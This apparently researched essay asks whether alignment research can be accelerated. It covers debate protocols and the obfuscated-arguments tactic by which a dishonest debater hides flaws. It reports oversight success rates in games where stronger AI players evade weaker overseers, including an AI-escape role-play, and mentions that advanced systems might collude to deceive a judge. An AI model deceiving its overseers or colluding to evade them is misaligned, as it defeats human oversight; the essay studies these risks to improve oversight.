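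The newest experiments are closer to how a developer would use debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the ratings a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy, and after seeing only the answer, and finds that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though either change could be partly due to chance. The difference between human and AI judges matters because training takes far more debates than people could read. Irving and colleagues already expected to train a model to predict human judges' decisions.

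### What happens when the gap in ability grows

OpenAI's Superalignment team had set itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. Its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor, rather than how to help the supervisor. The team trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. If GPT-4 learned to copy those answers faithfully, it would repeat the mistakes. But it might already be able to do the task, and need the answers only to identify which task was wanted.

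They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible score is 90%, the student has closed half the gap, so the PGR is 50%. GPT-4 achieved a PGR of about 50% on 22 sets of language questions. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident raised this to nearly 80%.

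The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to everyday alignment work. Results may also be worse with superhuman models, because GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, and nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman judgement. Burns and colleagues offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

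Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a strong player tries to get past a weaker overseer, and rated the players as chess players are rated:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

S and O are the ratings of the strong player and the overseer at that game. An overseer with an equal rating has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. A model's rating at a game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

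In debate, judges did better as their general ability rose, but debaters did not get better at misleading them as theirs rose. When the task was to hide a fault in a computer program, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Engels and colleagues then estimated how likely oversight is to succeed when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability.

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
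|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The chances of success are lower still when the system being overseen is stronger. Debate does best by far, but would still fail almost half the time. That result comes from a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. On another set, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability. Debate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

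These figures allow for a chain of overseers, in which people check one model, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps between overseer and model make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. This is the kind of serial work Soares describes, because someone has to establish that each model is trustworthy before it can be relied on to check the next.

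### The argument with a flaw that nobody can find

While most of the field was waiting for better models, a small group at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they changed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a new trick. They introduced a stricter format when debaters dodged questions. When debaters used an ambiguous phrase and decided later what it had meant, the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from when the statement was made. The human debaters had to imitate this copying, which software could do exactly.

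They then found a debating tactic they could not counter. The dishonest debater builds a long argument from many plausible steps, a few of which are false, without knowing which ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Barnes discussed it, among other lessons from human debates, in an April 2021 interview (Filan, 2021).

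Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes so that it would be extremely hard to factor. Quick tests show that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. The honest debater presents a proof that such a test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a size X and says that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof contains an error somewhere too.

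A judge might not be fooled by this example, because the two arguments look so different, but in the physics debates they looked alike. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find the false one in only one debate out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, the judge sees the same thing as when the argument is honest: ten correct steps and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere.

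AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the dishonest strategy takes little computation, but beating it can require an impossibly large calculation. The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by assuming players with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust little more than what the debaters could have written out in full and had checked step by step. More capable models do not obviously help, because the dishonest debater becomes more capable too.

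*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in June 2024, explains why the obvious fixes fail. An AI might reach an answer through a short argument that people can't follow, while a version they could follow would be too long even for the AI to write out. A debate has to explore the long version one piece at a time, and the natural ways of splitting it up allow flaws to stay hidden.

A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed a new design. One debater, the prover, splits the question into parts and answers each. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part and only states how likely each answer is to be right. These probabilities need to be accurate enough that the prover can't find their errors with the computing power it has. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. The prover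 doesn't know which claim is false either, so it gains nothing by challenging one of the estimates. Two claims at 50% are too weak to support a conclusion that needs both.

The guarantee holds only under certain stability assumptions, roughly that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. A long argument that fails if any one step fails may still be impossible to defend, even when it is correct. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that arguments are easier to trust when it would take many flaws to overturn them, so the new protocol helps most with the arguments that were already the least problematic. No one has yet shown that real models would learn to play the game as the theorem requires. This whole line of theory also mostly concerns the answers a judge could certify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the central question should instead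 be what a model can learn from the judge's decisions.

### Which delays were necessary

This table covers debate, the best-tested method. Times run from one publication to the next.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Proposal and test on digits (idea stated, first demonstration) | – | – |
| By April 2021 | Human debates expose obfuscated arguments | 35 | People to argue and judge |
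| April 2022 | Written arguments fail to help human judges | 12 | People to argue and judge |
| February 2024 | Khan and colleagues (leading model) | 22 | Models that argue well |
| July 2024 | Kenton and colleagues (test against simple alternatives) | 5 | Models that argue well |
| June 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | 11 | A new idea |

Debate has reached the fourth stage of maturity, with mixed results. It has not reached the fifth, because none of these experiments informed a decision about a deployed model. Developers may use debate internally without publishing the details, and some already use simpler, related methods. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI system supplies some of the ratings that people would otherwise give, but no opposing AI challenges them.

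Debate took 69 months to go from a proposal to a convincing demonstration on a leading model, compared with 20 months for sparse autoencoders. Much of that time was spent waiting for models that could argue. Irving and colleagues said in 2018 that dialogue systems were not ready, and in 2023 even GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a skilled human debater. Once models could debate well, the main comparisons took a few months. This fits Amodei's view that some alignment research can't start until the right models exist, but then goes quickly.

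Some of the improvement, though, came from better experiments rather than more capable models, and researchers could have designed those experiments earlier. Parrish and colleagues let their judges look at the story, while Khan and colleagues hid it from theirs, which left debate much more room to help. Khan and colleagues also selected the best of 16 drafts.

The human experiments did not have to wait. Irving and others called for them in the 2018 paper and had already built a website for one. A well-funded team could have run both of Parrish and colleagues' studies in 2019 and probably discovered obfuscated arguments the same year. Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory before Barnes and Christiano encountered it in practice. The delay occurred because few people were working on the question, and more money would have shortened it.

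The obfuscated arguments problem is better evidence for Soares. At least 50 months passed between its discovery and the prover-estimator protocol. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the leading time horizon doubled about seven times in that period, but progress on the problem came from a new way of setting up the game, not from those doublings. Still, the work probably required less than 50 months. The protocol depends on computational indistinguishability, which treats two things as identical if no feasible calculation can tell them apart. Cryptographers have used this idea since the 1980s, so, like the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders, it was available long before anyone applied it to this problem. A larger group of theorists might have made the connection sooner, but nobody could have planned when it would happen.

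How much the theoretical obstacle matters depends on what developers want from debate. If they want more accurate ratings on average, they can measure the improvement, and experiments since 2024 suggest that a year or two of work with capable models can achieve a good deal. But average accuracy on questions with known answers is not enough if they want to rely on the verdict when a debater more capable than the judge is trying to deceive them, because obfuscated arguments are most dangerous where nobody can check the answer. That use still needs theory, which has advanced at about the pace Soares would expect.

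Nobody knows whether AI debaters would discover obfuscation on their own, because the people in Barnes and Christiano's experiments were looking for ways to break the rules and the models of 2024 had little training in debate. Researchers could train debaters for much longer on questions with known answers and track the judges' accuracy. If accuracy kept rising, the problem might be rare enough to manage. If it rose at first and then fell as the debaters learned to hide their mistakes, better models would make oversight worse, and developers would have to wait for another idea.

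## Whether more people and money shorten the work

More money would probably have brought the human debate experiments forward by years, but it would have helped less with prover-estimator debate, which needed a new idea. Economists have a model of research that uses a single number for how much time extra people save, but they disagree widely about what that number is.

### How much speed extra researchers buy

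In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published the model that most later work starts from:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of technology (A). On the right, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts.

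For a programme with a fixed goal, β drops out of the comparison between a small team and a large one, because both face the same difficulties. What remains is simple:

time needed = present time / (staff multiple)^λ

Suppose 20 people would take eight years to finish a programme, and λ is 0.5. Doubling the speed then takes four times the staff. Finishing in one year means doubling the speed three times, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the staff, or 1,280 people. They would put in 1,280 researcher-years instead of 160, so finishing seven years sooner would take eight times as much labour.

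Published estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines many earlier studies and reports an average of about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older studies, several based on patents, whose estimates of a similar exponent range from 0.10 to 0.85.

The best evidence from software comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines its development from 2013 to 2024. The paper measures effort by the number of tests developers ran each day, and progress by how much less computation the engine needed to play equally well. It estimates λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But chess programmers can test every change automatically and get a clear score, which few alignment researchers can do.

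When Erdil and colleagues applied similar methods to the productivity of the whole American economy, they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The estimate is so uncertain because researchers and productivity both rose fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014. Extra researchers may have helped a lot while ideas became much harder to find, or helped a little while ideas became only slightly harder to find. Either explanation would produce much the same trends, so the 67 years of data were about as useful as three for telling them apart.

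Forecasters have to guess the exponent for AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, though its researchers say they know of no good evidence for the figure. It also assumes that half of software progress comes from researchers' thinking and half from the computing power they use for experiments, so the exponent is only 0.3 if a company doubles its researchers without buying more chips.

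This table applies the different values to the eight-year programme.

| λ | Basis | Staff needed to finish in one year | Time needed with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 33,000 times | 5.0 years |
| 0.3 | Forethought, more people but no more chips | 1,000 times | 4.0 years |
| 0.39 | Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 200 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | The example above | 64 times | 2.5 years |
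| 0.6 | Forethought, more people and more chips | 32 times | 2.0 years |
| 1 | No duplication | 8 times | 0.8 years |

The disagreement over λ matters most for extreme plans. Finishing in one year could take 32 times the staff if λ is 0.6, or 33,000 times if it is 0.2. Ten times the staff would save between three and six years anywhere in that range, so more funding would help substantially even if λ is low. But making up for lost time by hiring is expensive. Doubling the calendar time doubles progress, while at a λ of 0.5 a funder would need four times as many people to get the same result.

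The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Soares's view of leading alignment researchers also suggests that researchers are not interchangeable.

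### A ceiling on parallel research

Taken literally, the formula implies that enough people could finish a programme in any length of time, however short. At a λ of 0.5, about three and a half million people could do the eight-year programme in a week. Trammell thinks the standard model is wrong here. Doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because a second factory can do the same thing as the first. But a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if someone can find different useful work for them and combine the results.

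Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results. The effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can support. Suppose that in the example, current tools can support 16 times the present staff. Expanding to that size cuts the work from eight years to two. Expanding to 64 times the present staff would still leave it at two years, and the one-year schedule would require better tools.

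Soares's toy model and the four-year chain with 26 workers both have a ceiling of this kind. In the chain, λ is 1 up to the twenty-sixth worker and zero after that. A researcher who studied small teams in such a field would find excellent returns to hiring and no sign that those returns were about to stop.

Trammell names two sources of delay. One is the serial depth of experiments, in which each computation has to wait for earlier ones, and the other is coordination. Researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and combine what they find. Coordination can improve without faster chips, for example when teams share code and records of failed experiments, so money may reduce the delay from coordination.

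The argument is mainly about what happens once AI systems do AI research and the number of "researchers" grows explosively. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters, and the standard forecast of an explosion in AI progress stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
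- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says the question has "barely been studied". Researchers could study it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, then check whether better coordination tools raise it. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of running out of easy ideas, which was not possible with the productivity data.

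The result would not transfer directly to alignment. Training efficiency is a single number that every agent can check, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a piece of work is progress, which makes the work harder to divide and recombine. However, Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use that effort. If that is also true of alignment, a field of several hundred people may be far from the point where adding people stops helping. Examples from other fields don't settle the matter, because the number of people involved has ranged from one for the law of universal gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme.

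A funder who doesn't know where the ceiling is can still fund several attempts at the same goal. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, developed a mathematical model of this strategy as part of RAND's research on the US Air Force. Parallel projects may be most efficient in the early stages of development, when each is cheap, and the case for them is clearest when the technical advance sought is large. Alignment fits that description fairly well, since a first demonstration on a small model costs much less than one on a leading model. But as the earlier arithmetic for ten or a hundred approaches showed, extra attempts can't shorten the minimum time each one needs.

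### Adding people to a late project

Both models compare teams that are fully staffed from the start. Alignment funders are more likely to hire people partway through, perhaps in a hurry. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a warning now known as Brooks's law.

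New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the project. Someone has to divide the work again, and some of it can't be divided. A larger team also has more people to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190.

Suppose ten people are working on a project, and a manager adds five more. For three months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one experienced person's time. After that they are as productive as everyone else. Work that would have taken the original team six months now takes five and a half, but work that would have taken three months now takes three and a half. With these invented numbers, hiring saves time only if the original team had more than four and a half months of work left.

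Direct evidence for Brooks's law is scarce because nobody can run the same large project twice, with and without the extra staff. Brooks drew on his own experience and called the law an outrageous oversimplification. At the end of the 1980s, Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested it with a computer simulation of software projects and found that late hiring always made a project more expensive but did not always make it later. Both results depend on assumptions about training time and communication.

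Unlike building an operating system, alignment research doesn't require everyone to work on a single product, so a new group can start its own project without interrupting anybody. Brooks's law therefore matters most where newcomers need supervision, and it is a reason to hire early. Someone who needs two years to become useful is worth hiring if the danger threshold is six years away, but probably not if it is 18 months away.

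### How fast the alignment field has grown

By an informal count, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025, at 67 organisations. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research. Another 500 people worked on policy and other non-technical questions. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year.

The figures are rough estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesses based on what each organisation publishes. The 2022 count puts the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, and the 2025 count puts it at more than 100. The 2025 count uses each organisation's present size for past years too, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The field has grown more than twelvefold since 2016 using the 2022 count's figure for that year, or less than sixfold using the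 2025 count's.

The newest figures, from March 2026, cover only the companies. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives the column's tally of people focused on making AI safe as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally doesn't define a safety job, so it may include people who test products or write policy as well as alignment researchers, and it can't extend the earlier series.

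Capabilities research has grown much faster. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate it would grow twelvefold in three years, whereas growth of 21% a year would not even double it. OpenAI's staff includes salespeople and lawyers, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

Annual spending is harder to establish because the companies, which are among the largest employers, don't publish what they spend on safety research. Some grant programmes give a sense of scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical AI safety research. In July the British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund. If a year of one researcher's work costs $400,000 including computing power, $40 million pays for 100 researcher-years, a sixth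 of the whole field's work in 2025.

If λ is 0.5, a field growing by 21% a year works about 10% faster each year and takes more than seven years to double its speed. With no duplication, it would still take more than three and a half years, while the time horizon doubles in months.

Money alone may not raise the growth rate much. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. The interviewees reported plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even with funding, each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore hire mainly people who need little help, so the juniors have no way to become senior.

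There is no standard training period for alignment researchers. The fellowships that bring many people into the field last three months, and employers told MATS Research that this is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. A doctorate, the usual preparation for independent research in other sciences, commonly takes five years or more. If each senior researcher can train one junior at a time and the training takes four years, the number of senior researchers can double every four years, or grow by 19% a year. If each trains two juniors in three years, the number can triple every three years, or grow by 44% a year. At five months per doubling, the time horizon would double seven times in those three years.

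Some of the shortage arose because internal limits on staff numbers stopped several larger organisations from hiring people they had room for. Managers could remove such limits in weeks. Hiring more people who can start new lines of research would be harder. Employers currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing programme, but most of the technical organisations expect people who create new research approaches to be more valuable within two years. If Soares is right about serial work, the field has been short of such people all along.

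### Whether growth has sped up the research

More people and money may have shortened the work in interpretability. The three steps from feature visualisation in 2017 to the toy models of superposition in 2022 took an average of 19 months each. The next four, ending with the checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, took an average of nine months each. At 21% annual growth, the safety field roughly doubled in size between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second. If doubling the number of people doubled the speed, λ would be about 1, which is higher than nearly all the published estimates.

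That number is almost certainly too optimistic. Between the two periods, researchers also got better models to study, more computing power, and AI systems that could label millions of features. If these improvements explain the whole change, λ could be zero. The count also treats steps of different sizes as equal, such as starting a new field of study and running a comparison on existing autoencoders. People also remember recent events in finer detail, which makes recent gaps between steps look shorter.

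Debate research has the same problem, because the field grew over the same years in which models learned to argue. The record also leaves out programmes that never produced anything. If the field doubled in size and started twice as many programmes that failed, a table of successful steps would look no worse.

Counting publications each year wouldn't help much in judging whether more people and money shorten the work. More people write more papers whether or not the field gets closer to its goal, as happened with the work on reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders.

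Better evidence would come from an increase in staff that was unrelated to how promising the research looked. Otherwise, people may have joined because progress had already picked up. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an increase in computer chess, where the data are far better, and didn't find one. In alignment, a funder could create one by giving large budgets for several years to a random selection of equally good research programmes, and then compare how soon they and the others reached the next stage of maturity. A few dozen programmes might be enough to detect a large effect, though the experiment would take years.

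### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the closest thing to a crash programme so far. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

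OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months of a planned 48. It published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* five months after the team was announced, which shows that a well-equipped group can produce a substantial experiment quickly. But Soares already accepts that this kind of work is easier to divide among people.

A supporter of crash programmes can fairly say that nobody tried this one. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and former employees told reporters that it never received the promised share. Even that share was only a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would be a twentieth of the total once the company had four times as many.

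The episode doesn't support Soares's view either. The team broke up amid a dispute over the company's priorities, and no one has shown that extra people or chips had stopped helping by then. Its leaders set the four-year goal because they thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, not because they had added up the remaining steps. Failing to finish in ten months would have been consistent with the work needing three years or thirty.

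The case shows that an announced budget is a poor measure of research effort, and that institutions can cause delays that the research did not require. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work, so the field kept much of what the team knew, but experiments that relied on OpenAI's unreleased models were harder to continue elsewhere.

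## Whether AI researchers shorten the work

OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself. In 2023 no model was good enough to try this with, but several groups have tried since, so there is now evidence on whether automated alignment research saves calendar time.

How much time a faster researcher saves depends on which steps take the most time. A researcher has to think of an experiment and code it, wait for it to run, and judge whether the result is right. So far AI has saved a great deal of time on thinking and coding, some on waiting, and very little on judging results.

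### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to repair ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, as well as deception, social bias and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The faulty models were small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model.

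For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the score with the other four. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

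The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other scores 30%, while one that closes 50% on both scores 50%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

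The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had published on at least one of the faults. Their 30 ideas covered seven faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. According to Anthropic, the AI agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, and people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150 an hour.

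The contest favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, whose score was probably partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea helped without harming the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to do better than the people.

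The agents' advantage seems to have come from how quickly they could try something and see the score, rather than from better ideas. In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents were also not especially inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach based on published work, and runs that explored a wider variety of ideas did no better. Some of the work was serial, because the agents built on one another's results. When the researchers stopped them from reading those results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17%, though there was only one run of each kind.

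The method may work on stronger models too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the audit covered only those ten known faults.

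In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave agents the problem of training a strong model on a weak one's answers, which the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. Nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They put in those hours in days, while a person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

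Researchers chose these problems because a computer could score them, but everyday research is harder to score this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do tasks that the company's researchers give them, most of which may be unrelated to alignment. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

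Agents' success varied a lot with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code for running trained models. They also needed more help on longer jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

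An agent with a 46% success rate could save a lot of time or almost none, depending on whether someone can tell when it has failed. Suppose a project has ten consecutive steps, and the agent has a 46% chance of success at each. If someone can spot each failure immediately and have the agent try again, the project needs about 22 attempts, which a fast agent could finish quickly. If nobody can spot failures, the chance that all ten steps are right is about one in 2,400. Real tasks are harder than this example suggests, because an agent fails some of them every time.

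Outside evaluators don't think AI can fully automate AI research and development yet. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at tasks with a clear score, but thought it unlikely that the model could automate all of the work. Owen (2026) also concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can't, based on early evidence from a new test at the research group Epoch AI.

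### Conjectures that AI has proved

Soares took his examples of slow, serial thinking from mathematics and physics. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which was posed in 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

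Other results followed within weeks. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) describes how an AI system, on the third day of a run, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. OpenAI also released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected it to be 2.

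This is the best evidence so far against the claim that alignment research needs long serial times. Gifted people had worked on these problems for years without finishing, and AI systems completed the final steps in days. Soares may be right that people need years to reach certain ideas, but AI systems may not need as long.

People may have done most of the serial work before the machines started, because the models had learned from everything mathematicians had published since 1991, including partial results and techniques invented for related problems. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on papers published before 1992 and ask it for a proof. If it succeeded in a week, AI could compress the whole chain of work. If it failed while a model trained on the later papers succeeded, AI still needed the intervening decades of human work. Successes also attract more attention than failures,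 and P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, is still open.

Some alignment problems are similar enough to these that the same lesson applies. One example is the prover-estimator protocol for debate, which applied an old idea from cryptography to a problem that had been open for at least 50 months. An AI system that knew both fields might have made the connection in days. The protocol is still weak on long arguments that fail if any single step fails, and mathematicians can state that problem precisely too. Soares's preferred subject, the mathematics of goals and decisions, presumably contains more such problems.

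But AI proved conjectures that somebody had already stated, and even its surprising matrix multiplication result was a new answer to an old, exact question. Einstein and Grothendieck, by contrast, replaced the concepts used to state earlier questions. Alignment may need this kind of work. Researchers don't agree on what it means for a trained network to have a goal, so asking an AI to prove that a model has the right goals is not yet a well-defined request.

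The evidence on whether AI can find good research questions is mixed and comes from other fields. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on concrete approaches. That test scores proposals by how well they predict other people's research, so a good idea that nobody else had would also score badly.

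Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI working on mathematics can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts with little wasted effort, while a wrong idea in alignment may look right for years.

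Writing alignment theory in Lean would not remove this problem. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. That is a modest job for a conjecture about waves, but it could be most of the work for a theorem that a model is honest. Developers would learn very little from a flawless proof based on a poor definition of honesty.

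### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers can shorten the work by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them, though they can't make a training run finish sooner by thinking harder. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly. An AI model designed experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to design the next ones. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing time on an H100, a common AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

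A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half as much serial computing counts as twice as good. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If half of Soares's 25-year chain is waiting, the minimum is twelve and a half years. Reducing the number of experiments by a factor of 2.3 would cut that to about five and a half years, or between three and eleven given the uncertainty.

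Since December 2025 the saving in computing has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, but the scores that models finally reach have not accelerated in the same way. A small gain in score can presumably correspond to a large saving in computing once scores begin to level off. Sherburn's problems were also already defined, with a number to improve, so the result provides little evidence about choosing experiments for a question that is not yet precise.

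Researchers can also replace slow experiments with quick ones. Chen and colleagues used half-hour training runs, which let the agents try hundreds of ideas. But they did not test whether the repaired models would stay repaired after extensive further training on other tasks, and finding out requires doing that training. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast the results of experiments, so that researchers run only the most promising ones.

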